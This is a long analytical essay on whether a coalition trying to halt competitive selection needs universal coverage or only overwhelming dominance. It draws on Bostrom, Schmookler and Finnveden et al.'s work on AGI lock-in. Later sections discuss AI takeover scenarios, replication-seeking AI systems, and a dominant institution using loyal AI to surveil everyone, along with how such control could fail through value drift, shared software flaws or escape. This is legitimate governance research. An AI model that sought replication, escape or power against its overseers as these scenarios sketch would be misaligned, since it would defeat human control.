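# Universal coverage or overwhelming power: what a coalition needs to halt competitive selection

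## Competitive selection and the two ways a coalition might stop it

Competitive selection is the process by which actors, practices or values that gain resources faster come to control a growing share of the world, whether or not anyone wants that result. The actors can be firms, states, religions or species. A firm that pays for clean production loses customers to one that dumps its waste, and a state with a small army may lose land to one that conscripts. The process requires only that some actors grow faster than others and that the differences between them last.

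People who dislike where competitive selection leads can agree to stop competing in the harmful way, but those who don't agree remain a problem. One view is that the agreement must cover every actor, since anyone left out will keep growing. Another is that the group only needs enough power to suppress outsiders. A third is that strong defenses could make both universal agreement and overwhelming power unnecessary.

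### The spread of farming

Guive Assadi's main historical example in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the spread of farming at the end of the Stone Age. Farming yields more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support more people. When their growing populations led them to fight hunter-gatherers over territory, the farmers tended to win. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed. Yet early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called the transition "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it. Stone Age people could not coordinate across the globe, so humanity never had the option of refusing.

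Assadi offers this only as a plausible reading of the evidence. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he acknowledged that we lack memoirs from the period in which people explain that they never wanted to farm. Ancient DNA supports one part of the story. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* reports that genetic studies have shifted a long debate toward the view that farmers from the Aegean and western Anatolia expanded into Europe from about 8,600 years ago, rather than locals simply copying farming from their neighbors. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, combined simulations with ancient DNA and likewise found little cultural transmission, although modern Europeans still carry 10–15% hunter-gatherer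 ancestry. These results show who replaced whom in Europe, but they don't establish that food yields or fighting caused the replacement, or that hunter-gatherers would have turned farming down.

Assadi calls a repeat of this on a larger scale an evolutionary future, meaning one that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. The test is whether the dominant actors at the start would have chosen it. Its inhabitants may be quite content with it, since competition will have shaped their preferences too. A compromise that fully satisfies nobody still counts as chosen, and so does a market that a government sets up on purpose. An evolutionary future is not bad by definition.

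### Workers that copy themselves

The example from the future is digital minds, meaning AI systems or computer emulations of human brains that do most of the world's paid work. Such a worker could copy itself easily, and people could edit it to suit its job. Variants that earn more would multiply. Assadi thinks digital minds might evolve greater focus, more joy in their work, or more fear of doing it badly. Traits that use computing time without earning income would tend to disappear, much as whales lost their feet. In the interview, he mentions an interest in music as one trait that might disappear.

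The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, had earlier described how the shedding might happen. Emulated people start by outsourcing their arithmetic to a specialist program, then their language, and eventually the decisions about their own lives. Those who prefer to keep these functions are free to do so, but they are less efficient and lose ground over time. The process may end in a rich and intricate society in which no one is conscious. In a milder scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except drudgery. Bostrom predicts neither outcome. He allows that bundles of ability roughly the size of a human mind might turn out to be the most efficient arrangement, in which case the outsourcing would stop. He claims only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that it would.

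In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) simulated competitive selection on a very small scale. Twenty agents, all running the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, did arithmetic with five-digit numbers. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instruction that tells a model how to behave. Every answer earned 100 units of currency, right or wrong, and every token of output (a word or a piece of one) cost 1 unit. New agents with altered copies of the most profitable agents' prompts replaced those that went bankrupt.

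Over 25 rounds, average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, as expected. Accuracy also fell, from 37% to 10%, though the market neither rewarded nor penalized it. Agents that wrote less also got fewer sums right, so selection against long answers lowered accuracy too. When the experimenters instead fined wrong answers and charged nothing for tokens, accuracy rose to 94%. When they replaced agents at random, accuracy drifted upward, so rewriting the prompts does not explain the collapse. None of the agents decided to be careless, since none ever learned the payment rule.

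But the experimenters supplied the bankruptcies and the copying themselves, and researchers disagree about how soon anything similar could happen outside a laboratory. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defend their warning about AI systems that evolve. They say Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution of such systems would be a serious threat but thinks they overstate how close it is.

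Recent history also raises an objection. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, and people in rich countries have fewer children than they could support, yet no fitter competitor has displaced them. Assadi and Bostrom both suspect that this slack is temporary. Incomes are well above subsistence because economies have grown faster than populations, and Bostrom points out that this depends partly on how slowly humans reproduce. A population of emulated minds might double in days. Assadi adds that technology has lately changed too fast for selection to take full effect, since a practice that suits one level of technology becomes obsolete before it has spread everywhere. If technology eventually levels off, the practices that suit it will have time to spread. The step about population is the weakest of these, and Assadi called it open and debatable in the interview.

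AI makes the question more pressing because software can be copied quickly, while a human expert needs years of training. It also puts pressure on firms and states that insist on human control, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues will fall behind those that hand decisions to AI systems.

### Losing what one has, and losing one's share

Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they keep their consciousness and their interests in things like friendship, art and play. Fitter agents could outcompete them in the ordinary biological sense, gradually taking their resources until they go extinct, which is roughly what happened to most hunter-gatherers. But eudaemonic agents might also keep all their resources, and perhaps their numbers, while their shares of the population and of the world's wealth keep shrinking.

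A small gap in growth rates is enough for this. Suppose a group begins with 90% of the world's wealth and grows at 2% a year, while everyone else grows at 3%. After about 225 years, the two sides have equal wealth. After 500 years, the group is about 20,000 times richer than at the start but holds only about 6% of the world's wealth. If the group grows more slowly because of rules it has imposed on itself, the lost percentage point is its cost of restraint, which is the growth or military strength a coalition loses each year by keeping its own rules.

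Bostrom counts the shrinking share as a disaster too, because the faster-growing agents would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have served better purposes. He also doubts that the losing side could defend its property against them forever, so it may eventually lose everything else too. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction for humans in an economy run by AI. In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth but have less and less influence over the economy's direction. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs.

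What a group has to do depends on which of the two losses it fears. A group that only wants to keep its own land and customs needs secure property, but one that cares what happens to the rest of the world has to do something about other people's growth.

### What the coalition needs

A restraining coalition is a group of actors that agree to give up practices that win in competition but lead to outcomes they do not want, and to stop others from using those practices. An outsider is an actor that has not accepted the coalition's rules. If members only give up the practices themselves, outsiders gain the advantage, so the coalition also has to change which practices win.

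A model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) gives the simplest version of that change. It starts from the fact that, for now, people decide which AI systems to deploy, fund and replicate. Let m be the number of copies a system would make if nothing held it back. A compliant system loses a fraction c of those copies by behaving as people want, so it makes m(1 − c). A system that puts its own replication first avoids that loss, but people who detect it restrict its copying by a penalty π, so it makes m(1 − π). Compliance spreads when π is larger than c. Other coalitions face much the same condition, since offenders must lose more by breaking the rules than they would by keeping them. But this version of the model assumes that every offender is detected and penalized, while the disagreement about coalitions concerns offenders who escape the penalty.

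Universal coverage means that the rules bind every actor able to compete. A coalition can achieve it by membership, if everyone consents, or by jurisdiction, if the rules apply with or without consent. Bostrom gives the usual reason for demanding it, which is that if only some powers restrain themselves, selection returns at a higher level, between those powers and the rest. Müller and his co-authors want something like this for AI. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they recommend that central human control over the "reproduction" of AI systems be "absolute and complete".

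A coalition is dominant if it has enough power to stop all outsiders, even combined, from using the forbidden practices or becoming rivals. The outsiders can be numerous and hostile, and the coalition does not need their consent. Its margin is the ratio of its power to the combined power of all outsiders, so a coalition with 90% of the world's power has a margin of nine to one. The required margin is the lowest ratio at which the coalition can suppress outsiders.

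Two of Bostrom's terms come up often in this debate. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy (Bostrom 2005, *What is a Singleton?*). A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other strengths sufficient for complete world domination. An actor with such a lead could use it to set up a singleton, though a singleton could also come about by agreement.

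The two requirements differ on whether a coalition can leave a small outsider alone. In the growth example, a group that begins with 99% of the world's wealth instead of 90% still loses its majority, but after about 470 years instead of 225. Someone who insists on universal coverage will say that the larger start only delayed the loss, while someone who thinks dominance is enough will say that 470 years is plenty of time to step in.

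### Consent, jurisdiction and reach

Calling an actor "covered" can mean that it has agreed to the rules, that it is subject to them, or that someone could physically reach it to enforce them. An actor often meets some of these conditions but not others.

States that have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have consented to its rules, but the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot use force against a state that breaks them. As Assadi describes it, the agency, which helps countries obtain civilian nuclear power, can withhold its aid, and global institutions in general have to rely on similarly weak incentives and penalties. By contrast, a state has jurisdiction over a burglar, so its law binds him even though he never agreed to it. The sociologist Max Weber defined a state by its successful claim to the monopoly of legitimate physical violence within a territory, and this monopoly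 backs its jurisdiction.

Universal coverage does not require unanimity, because a world government can have jurisdiction over countries that never consented to join. Assadi finds it much easier to imagine nearly all countries joining such a government voluntarily than every country doing so, and he thinks consent and violence might both play a part in forming one.

Reach depends on geography and technology. Assadi's example is the Andamanese, hunter-gatherers on islands in the Indian Ocean. Until ships could get to them, no farming society could compete with them for their land, whatever laws or armies it had at home. The islanders could not threaten the farmers either. Universal coverage concerns only actors able to compete, so it would not have needed to include them. Bostrom similarly says that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay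 within reach of Earth, and that several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other. An outsider is harder for a coalition to deal with if the coalition cannot reach it today but it may be able to reach the coalition later.

### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi names three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future. They correspond to the positions above, though not one to one.

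- A world government could ban practices that bring an economic or military advantage but lead somewhere undesirable. This is universal coverage by jurisdiction. Assadi considers two routes to it, voluntary union and conquest, and conquest is dominance carried through to the end.
- Strong multilateral coordination would let a group of actors enforce restraint on one another with no government above them. On a small scale this happens already. The fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licenses in the 1970s, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and policed the scheme themselves. If every competitor joins, the result is universal coverage by membership. If some stay out, the members need either their consent or dominance over them.
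- A strong defensive advantage would let each community ignore its competitors without losing its own future to them. It depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend, at given levels of resources and technology. This is the third view, on which nobody needs a coalition at all.

Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future without a world government, strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage. If that is right, the probability of such a future is at least the product of three probabilities: that there is no world government, that there is no strong coordination given no world government, and that there is no strong defensive advantage given neither of the others. If each is one half, the chance is at least one in eight, assuming that neither extinction nor a seizure of power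 by AI systems comes first. Assadi does not argue for particular numbers. The true probability could be higher than the product, because a world government could restrain competition but might not.

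## The argument that every actor must be covered

The case for universal coverage comes mainly from Bostrom's paper on human evolution. He assumes, without claiming to know, that if nobody intervenes, agents who care only about multiplying will displace those who still care about friendship, art and play. He finds two ways to stop this. People could prevent single-minded agents from arising, or change social conditions so that the agents they value do better.

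### Why prevention is not enough

Preventing new kinds of agent from arising would take more than preventing copying errors. Digital minds don't have to mutate, because an emulated person could check several times that a copy matches the original before running it, and error-correcting codes could reduce copying mistakes to almost nothing. Biological parents could screen embryos or use cloning. But emulated people who swap mental modules could end up with combinations that nobody predicted, and people may come to want different things after installing a new ability, growing up or meeting a persuasive idea. Bostrom thinks that ruling all of this out might take a frozen society, with no experiments on oneself and no social reorganization, and he considers such a society undesirable in itself.

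Besides, some of these agents probably exist already. Bostrom assumes that at least a few people alive now would copy themselves many times if they could, and would happily give up leisure to get ahead. They would multiply even if no new ones appeared, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. He therefore gives prevention only a supporting role, for example through laws against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

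### How selection comes back between powers

The other option is to change which agents do best. A government could ban people from outsourcing their mental functions, but Bostrom assumes that outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs, so a ban would be expensive. He thinks it would be better to tax outsourcing and subsidize minds that stay whole. Firms would still outsource where the gains are largest.

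Bostrom doubts that people who value such minds could sustain them by paying for them without government involvement. More productive agents might rob these people, openly or by getting governments to pass unfair laws. Their values, or their descendants' values, could drift. There is also a free-rider problem. A million people may all want such minds to exist in the distant future, but each can see that one contribution makes almost no difference, so nobody pays.

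So some authority has to set the rules, and trouble starts if there are several. Bostrom argues roughly as follows.

1. A local power can control selection inside its own territory, using taxes, subsidies and bans.
2. If it favors the agents it values over more productive ones, it gives up some output. (If those agents were already the most productive, they would not need the favor.)
3. Rival powers that only want to maximize output don't make this sacrifice, so they grow faster.
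4. Selection now operates between powers instead of between individuals. In the long run the restrained power becomes marginal, dies out or repeals its policies.

The only power safe from this is one with no external competitors, which is why Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution.

Bostrom says that if the losing power's leaders can see that their policies will ruin them, they may scale the policies back long before a rival overtakes them, so changes that would otherwise take a long time could happen almost at once. An outsider that is still small could therefore undo a policy of restraint, provided that everyone expects the outsider to grow. But leaders who can see that far ahead might instead stop the outsider while it is small, an option Bostrom does not discuss.

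Some restraints do not reduce output. Turchin (2026), in *Multilevel Selection in Cultural Macroevolution*, argues that selection pressures on many traits of states and empires act in opposite directions at different levels of organization. For example, a soldier who hangs back is more likely to survive than one who fights, but an army full of soldiers who hang back will lose. A state that punishes hanging back restrains competition among its own people and becomes stronger as a result, so competition between states already favors such rules. Bostrom's argument applies instead to rules that leave the whole group with less, such as a subsidy for minds that spend part of their time on music.

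### The parable of the tribes

Schmookler (1984), in *The Parable of the Tribes*, reached a similar view twenty years before Bostrom, reasoning from war rather than economics. He starts from the premise that human populations tend to grow. Natural limits held hunter-gatherer bands in check, but a civilized society can keep adding people and territory until it runs into another society doing the same. It must then either stop at the border and face scarcity as its population grows, or keep expanding through aggression. With no authority above them all, some societies will choose aggression.

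Then comes the parable. Several tribes live within reach of one another, and all but one choose peace. The exception is strong and wants to expand. Schmookler sees four possible outcomes for a tribe that it threatens:

- Destruction. The aggressor kills the people and takes the land. European settlers did this to native peoples in parts of Australia and the Americas.
- Absorption. The aggressor conquers the tribe and remakes it to serve its own purposes.
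- Withdrawal. The tribe flees to somewhere remote and undesirable, as some peoples of the Amazon appear to have done. Schmookler thinks this only buys time, because the stronger societies keep extending their reach.
- Imitation. The tribe defends itself successfully, but to do so it has to adopt the aggressor's organization and technology. Japan watched European powers divide up much of Asia and industrialized so that they would not do the same to Japan.

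In all four cases the aggressor's methods spread. A single aggressive tribe is enough to cause this because, in Schmookler's words, "anyone can impose upon all the necessity for power". He adds that if one part of the world united and lived in peace, it would still be vulnerable to aggressors from elsewhere.

Bostrom and Schmookler worry about different outsiders. A peaceful country that outgrows everyone else is a problem for Bostrom, but Schmookler's tribes could ignore it unless it turned on them. Schmookler's aggressor only needs to be better at fighting, not more productive. To address both dangers, a coalition has to watch for outsiders who attack and outsiders who merely grow.

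The parable's four outcomes also leave out joint defense. The threatened tribes meet the aggressor one at a time, but nine peaceful tribes acting together might stop one warlike tribe without each becoming as warlike. They would still need weapons and some common command, so Schmookler could fairly say that they had adopted some of the ways of power. But how much they must adopt depends on the aggressor's strength relative to their combined strength. A weak aggressor would force them to adopt very little, so the claim that one aggressor is enough holds only for an aggressor of some strength.

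Schmookler argues that selection for power has been an extremely important force in history, but that human choice has shaped it too. He lists antibiotics and the idea of liberty among the things that can spread because people want them. He also concedes that the main trends in civilization don't prove his theory just because they made societies more powerful, since many of the same changes helped people reach other goals.

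### How long a passive coalition lasts

Bostrom says only that the "long run" in which restrained powers lose may be quite short. A simple illustrative model, not Bostrom's own, shows what the timing depends on.

Let g be the yearly growth rate of the outsiders' resources and c the coalition's cost of restraint, so that the coalition grows at g − c. Let R be the ratio of the coalition's resources to those of all outsiders together, and R0 its value at the start. After t years

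R(t) = R0·e^(−ct).

The growth rate g cancels out, so a booming world economy doesn't help the coalition. Only the difference matters. Now let m be the required margin. Setting R(t) equal to m and solving for t gives

T = ln(R0/m)/c.

T is how long the coalition can wait before it can no longer intervene. The previous section's example of a group with 90% of the world's wealth has R0 = 9, m = 1 and c = 1%. The formula gives 220 years instead of 225 because it compounds growth continuously rather than once a year.

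If m is 3, the results in years are:

| Coalition's share at the start | R0 | c = 0.1% | c = 1% | c = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 1,100 | 110 | 11 |
| 95% | 19 | 1,850 | 185 | 18 |
| 99% | 99 | 3,500 | 350 | 35 |
| 99.9999% | 999,999 | 12,700 | 1,270 | 127 |

A coalition's duration grows only with the logarithm of R0, so widening coverage has a limited effect. Going from 95% to 99.9999% cuts the outsiders' share by a factor of 50,000, but the coalition lasts only about seven times as long. Each tenfold increase in R0 adds about 230 years when c is 1%. Reducing the cost does more. A coalition with 95% of resources that cuts its cost from 1% to 0.5% lasts about 370 years, slightly longer than one that expands to 99% at the old cost. This is another reason to prefer Bostrom's taxes and subsidies to outright bans.

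As long as restraint reduces the coalition's lead by a fixed amount each year, any finite head start eventually runs out. T is infinite only if there are no outsiders. If there are any, the coalition has to suppress them before T.

Digital outsiders could make these times much shorter. If they began with a millionth of the world's resources and doubled their power every week while the coalition stood still, they would reach the required margin after a little over 18 doublings, or about four months. Their power probably wouldn't keep doubling that fast, because copies need computers to run on, but a coalition that planned on having centuries could still be badly wrong.

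The model leaves out a lot:

- The coalition does nothing to slow the outsiders down, even when it could do so cheaply.
- No technology spreads between the two sides. Outsiders who copied the coalition's inventions would catch up sooner. If the coalition could borrow inventions from outsiders without breaking its own rules, it would last longer.
- The outsiders act as a single bloc and waste nothing on fighting each other, and resources translate directly into power.
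- The required margin is simply set at three. This matters most for a coalition with a thin lead. If m were 10, a coalition with 95% of resources would have 64 years at a 1% cost instead of 185.
- The cost stays constant, which is probably the least safe of these assumptions.

If the growth penalty of restraint changes over time, the coalition keeps its margin as long as the penalty's running total stays below ln(R0/m). For a coalition that starts with 95% and needs a margin of three to one, the limit is about 1.85. If its penalty starts at 1% a year and halves every century, the total never exceeds about 1.44 and the ratio settles near 4.5 to one. The coalition always remains able to suppress others, even though it never does. So the claim that a passive coalition must eventually fail depends on the penalty staying high. Bostrom gives reasons to think that it could, but he doesn't show that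 it will.

### Outsiders who do no harm

Bostrom himself does not want to change every agent's incentives. He thinks many agents without the traits he values would be harmless and some would be useful, much as humans benefit from other species that pose no serious threat. The dangerous ones would shrink the total room available for the agents he cares about. Property-owning robots with no feelings might reduce those agents' share of the world's resources but still leave them with more in absolute terms, if the robots created enough new wealth.

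This seems to conflict with his view that a shrinking share is a disaster even for agents who lose nothing they own. The two are compatible if what matters is where the outsiders' resources come from. An outsider who makes something that nobody else would have made takes nothing from the coalition, but one who gets first to unclaimed land or sunlight uses up resources the coalition might have put to better use. A coalition could therefore leave many outsiders alone and concentrate on those who compete with it for unclaimed resources.

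But harmless outsiders may become dangerous as they grow. Bostrom's first worry about markets was theft, and a larger outsider is better placed to steal. Once the coalition's power advantage falls below the required margin, its safety depends on what the outsiders want. The coalition might accept that risk from outsiders whose motives it understands well, but the risk is much larger with agents that competition keeps reshaping.

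### If competition is so strong, why does so much inefficiency survive?

Many practices persist even though they seem to put people at a competitive disadvantage. Besides small families and strict rules on nuclear power, Assadi points to political constitutions and many features of the world religions, which trace back to particular decisions and have lasted even though they don't seem to be the most competitive options. In 1787 John Adams predicted that America's new institutions would take thousands of years to wear out completely.

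States have also rarely disappeared since 1945, although half the countries on a world map from 1816 no longer exist, according to the publisher's summary of Fazal's *State Death*. Fazal attributes the fate of states largely to political geography and changing norms of conquest. If she is right about the norms, selection between states has weakened considerably without a world government. A defender of Bostrom could reply that a widely shared, enforced norm is a partial version of what he is asking for, since he counts even a moral code as a possible singleton if it provides for its own stability and enforcement. That reply saves the argument but makes its conclusion much less demanding than it first sounds. Norms against conquest also don't stop a rival from growing faster.

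The other reply is that selection is slow. Schmookler calls it "a patient process" in which weaker ways of life may survive beside stronger ones for centuries before a powerful neighbor absorbs them. Selection is also slow in the model above, where a practice that lowers a country's annual growth by 0.1 percentage points takes nearly 700 years to halve the country's position relative to others. No country has restricted nuclear power for nearly that long, so the survival of these restrictions is weak evidence against strong selection. But a few decades are also too short to support the theory, and people who rely on it are mostly relying on the farming transition, colonial conquest and the logic of the argument.

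Assadi's two reasons for expecting competition to return are easier to judge in terms of c. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only limited wealth, today's surplus may not last, and a cost that is trivial for a rich society could be fatal to people struggling to survive.

His other reason, the speed of technological change, means that c keeps changing. The cost of a practice is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so the ratio goes up and down instead of steadily falling. This seems to explain well why the model's constant cost doesn't describe the last two centuries. It also implies that the model would fit better if technology had levelled off, and nobody knows when that will be. On the evidence so far, a coalition that fears being outgrown has less reason to hurry than Bostrom's more dramatic scenarios suggest, unless its competitors can copy themselves.

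### Universal membership, or no unsuppressed rivals?

Bostrom's argument rules out leaving serious competitors alone, but it doesn't require everyone to join. He says a singleton must have no external competitors and must be able to keep internal challengers from overturning it. It could be a democratic world government, a world dictatorship or a stable alliance of leading powers, among other forms he lists. Such an alliance leaves out the lesser powers, and a dictatorship doesn't need anyone's agreement.

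He even describes how such an alliance might emerge from a war. One would expect the less efficient side to die out in a long struggle over resources, as happens with plants and animals. But intelligent agents can make alliances, and advanced ones might be able to prove that they have committed themselves permanently. Some of the agents Bostrom values could then strike a good bargain with the coalition that goes on to win, and its members would be safe afterwards because none of them could switch sides. He regards this as a costly and risky detour and would prefer to set up a singleton directly. Either way, what protects the survivors is that no one is left who can challenge them. (He also warns that a singleton could make it more likely that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent, and he treats the question of what to promote now as a separate one.)

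Schmookler reaches a similar conclusion. His remedy for the struggle between societies is a world order that uses power to control power. In an afterword to the second edition, he discusses Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait, which an international coalition reversed by force. He thought the world would accomplish a great deal if it could establish that any power no greater than Iraq must observe certain norms. He did not expect such an order to force China out of Tibet, because China was too strong. So he was willing to start with an order that bound only the states it could bind, though he hoped for more later.

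Universal membership would not be enough on its own. Even if every actor joins, a member with a millionth of the world's resources could later leave. If the others only watch, the countdown restarts with them holding 99.9999% of resources, and if they fall behind by 1% a year, they have about 1,270 years left. Bostrom's own case against prevention gives good reason to expect such departures, since people's values change and new kinds of agent keep appearing. The members therefore have to be able to stop anyone who leaves. That may be easier than stopping someone who never joined, because a former member may have disarmed or let inspectors in. But if the coalition can stop a former member by force alone, it could presumably stop an equally strong outsider too.

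## The argument that dominance over outsiders is enough

If a coalition can stop an outsider by force, it doesn't need the outsider's agreement. People who think dominance is enough start from this point, but they also have to show that a coalition could keep such power for a very long time and use it without losing what it set out to protect.

### What a singleton has to be able to do

Bostrom's singleton can prevent threats to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. Neither power depends on consent, so a population that hated its singleton but could do nothing about it would still be living under one.

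A singleton could be a government, an alliance, a self-enforcing moral code, a superintelligent machine that nobody can threaten, an uploaded human mind that has enhanced itself and taken over the world, or a set of values that all advanced cultures come to share. All of these can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races or a rush to grab unclaimed resources in space. A singleton could leave many independent agents free to pursue their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a superintelligent one might guarantee security so discreetly that its inhabitants hardly noticed it.

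No coalition could literally prevent every threat. The blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (Technically Exists, 2018) points out that no agency could prevent the end of the universe. For a coalition worried about competitors, it is enough that no other actor can overthrow it or escape its control.

A dominant coalition isn't automatically a singleton, because dominance doesn't guarantee control over taxation and territory. The coalition might be able to destroy any rival's army without being able to collect taxes in the rival's cities. But it could become a singleton. Bostrom suggests that an actor with a decisive technological lead could stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies that matter for its security. It could do this by blocking its rivals' research in a few fields while leaving their schools and courts alone.

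He thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, because human organization has grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. Assadi describes the same trend but adds that no state has ever ruled the whole world. He also notes that even a world government that lasted a million years would rule for only a tiny fraction of the time left before Earth stops supporting life.

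### An alliance that its members cannot leave

An alliance of leading powers looks like one of the weaker forms of singleton, because alliances tend to break up. The permanent commitments in Bostrom's wartime alliance therefore rely on new technology, perhaps for scanning minds and controlling motivation. He expects agents who care about art and friendship and agents who only want to multiply to join several shifting alliances together, rather than fight a war against each other as two separate sides. The alliances would all compete to recruit agents who were still uncommitted.

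*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) proposes that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise between them, then give those systems enough military power to enforce it. No one would have to alter their own mind. This would address what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which two sides would both gain from a deal but neither can trust the other to keep it once the balance of power has shifted. If the enforcer is stronger than both sides and neither can recall it, neither could use a shift in power between them to break the deal. Each side would still need a way to check that the enforcer embodies the compromise, and both would have to hand over their weapons at some point, which is when they would gain most from cheating.

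These devices protect an alliance's members from each other but do not reconcile the people it has defeated or left out. According to Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt thinks such domination is unstable. Subordinate groups will struggle to be recognized as equals, and suppressing them can take considerable resources. Even the rulers get little satisfaction from being recognized by people they look down on. Wendt concludes that only mutual recognition is stable. Because states could still withdraw from it, he thinks securing it would take a world state.

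If Wendt is right, suppression takes additional resources every year, and a coalition that barely has enough to maintain its own rules may not have enough to run an empire too. But much of the trouble that subordinates can cause comes from the work they do, since an empire usually needs some of them as soldiers, clerks and taxpayers.

### Institutions run by loyal machines

Finnveden and his co-authors consider what happens when that need disappears. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The goal might be to make all decisions democratically, ban certain weapons or honor a particular religion. They only briefly discuss whether anyone would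 build such institutions.

Their headline claim does not require everyone to join. It begins with "a large majority of the world's economic and military powers" agreeing to set up such an institution and giving it the means to defend itself. The rest can refuse. The detailed argument then makes three assumptions about what they call a dominant institution:

1. Nobody can contest its military and economic dominance.
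2. It can produce any number of AI agents that reliably share its goals and go on sharing them.
3. It will try to survive and to keep its coercive power for as long as possible.

In the past, many governments fell because soldiers or officials turned against them or stood aside during a coup. Loyal AI systems would not do that. They could command the army and run the power plants, factories and administration, so a general strike by everyone else would achieve nothing, and the only way left to hurt the institution would be to attack it.

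To prevent attacks, the institution could build more loyal AI systems than there are humans and disloyal AI systems combined, and assign a loyal system to watch each human and each disloyal system. The watchers would sometimes miss something, but a serious plot would probably take many steps that looked dangerous, and the institution could learn from every mistake it noticed. It could also let the population change the system by voting, even while making revolution impossible.

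Finnveden and colleagues think the part of the argument about holding off challengers is solid. They are less sure that AI systems would stay loyal, because a system's goals might change as it keeps learning about the world. They suggest safeguards such as regularly resetting systems to a well-tested state, having many copies judge a question separately and vote, and consulting a fresh copy with the original values before any major decision. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but say they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

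For a coalition that has yet to win, the first assumption matters most. A coalition might have 80% of the world's military power and still face an opponent it dares not attack, so a large majority doesn't guarantee uncontested dominance. The paper's argument starts from the point where a coalition has already achieved that dominance. It gives good reasons to think that a dominant institution with loyal AI could stay dominant, but it doesn't establish how large a majority must be to become dominant.

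### What it would cost to watch everyone

The paper roughly estimates the cost of constant surveillance at 2022 prices. Renting eight A100s (Nvidia AI chips) cost about $10 an hour, and together they could perform 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second, which is probably at least as many as a human brain.

That comes to about $88,000 a year for one watcher running around the clock. One for each of 8 billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times what the whole world produced in 2022. The chips that existed could also run only a few million systems of that size. Individual surveillance was therefore far out of reach when the paper came out, and the claim that it would take only a small fraction of productive capacity depends on how prices and wealth change.

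The authors cite estimates that the price of computation has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After ten years at the slow end of that range, the bill would be nearly $120 trillion, still more than the world's output in 2022. At the fast end, it would be about $2.3 trillion, or a little over 2% of that output. They also expect AGI to make computing cheaper and the world much richer. This seems reasonable to me for a world that has had AGI for some time, but a coalition that had only just built it might find the bill very large.

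An institution may be able to avoid the full cost of watching everyone. People need little watching while they sleep, one system might watch several people, and most people are in no position to threaten anyone. Watching only the tenth of the population with access to dangerous equipment would cost a tenth as much.

Watching other AI systems is harder than watching people, because a loyal system may not understand what a much more capable one is doing, or why. The authors conclude that the institution might have to stay at the cutting edge of AI, possibly by prohibiting any AI superior to its own.

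### The least it would have to control

Finnveden and his co-authors think a dominant institution could probably manage with much less than constant surveillance, though they call this part of their argument more speculative. They name three things it might need to control.

- **Military capability.** A challenger could build defenses strong enough to hold out, or weapons strong enough to destroy the institution. Such defenses would be difficult to build against a far stronger opponent and easy to detect. Weapons would have to cause destruction all over the world, because the institution would keep copies of everything important in many places. Preventing that might take extensive surveillance, but any civilization that wanted to survive would face the same problem.
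- **Escape.** People who left for parts of space that the institution didn't control could build a rival there.
- **Ideas, possibly.** Human dictators censor because they depend on supporters who might be persuaded. An institution with loyal AI would have little reason to, unless some of its systems stayed loyal only when shielded from certain arguments, or unless it needed to keep a particular technology from spreading.

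This list protects the institution itself. A coalition that formed to protect something else may need more. Suppose it wants a world full of minds that enjoy music, and it forbids outsiders to have advanced weapons or leave the planet. Outsiders could still fill their own land with mindless workers and buy more land. The coalition would survive, but the outsiders' share of the world would keep growing. Elsewhere in the paper, the authors say that the institution would also stop anyone from building a rival of similar economic strength. That sets a very high limit on the outsiders' growth, so a coalition that cares about its share of the world would have to step in much earlier.

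The authors say they are most uncertain about cybersecurity. Some hacks might cause worldwide trouble where power is centralized but do little harm where it isn't. Keeping copies in many places protects very well against accidents. If ten sites each had a 1% chance of failing each year, and the failures were independent, all ten would fail in the same year about once in 10^20 years. But if the sites run the same software, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can attack all ten on the same day. An outsider might need only a small team to find such a flaw, so its economic size would be a poor guide to how dangerous it was.

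One response is to divide command of the force. Jebari and Adler describe a proposal by the political scientist Daniel Deudney for a worldwide federal institution that would restrain nuclear weapons without a central monopoly on force. Using the weapons would require several separate authorities to agree, so a hacker or would-be dictator would have to capture all of them. But Deudney's arrangement is meant to slow the use of force, and a coalition facing an outsider that doubles its strength every week might have to act fast.

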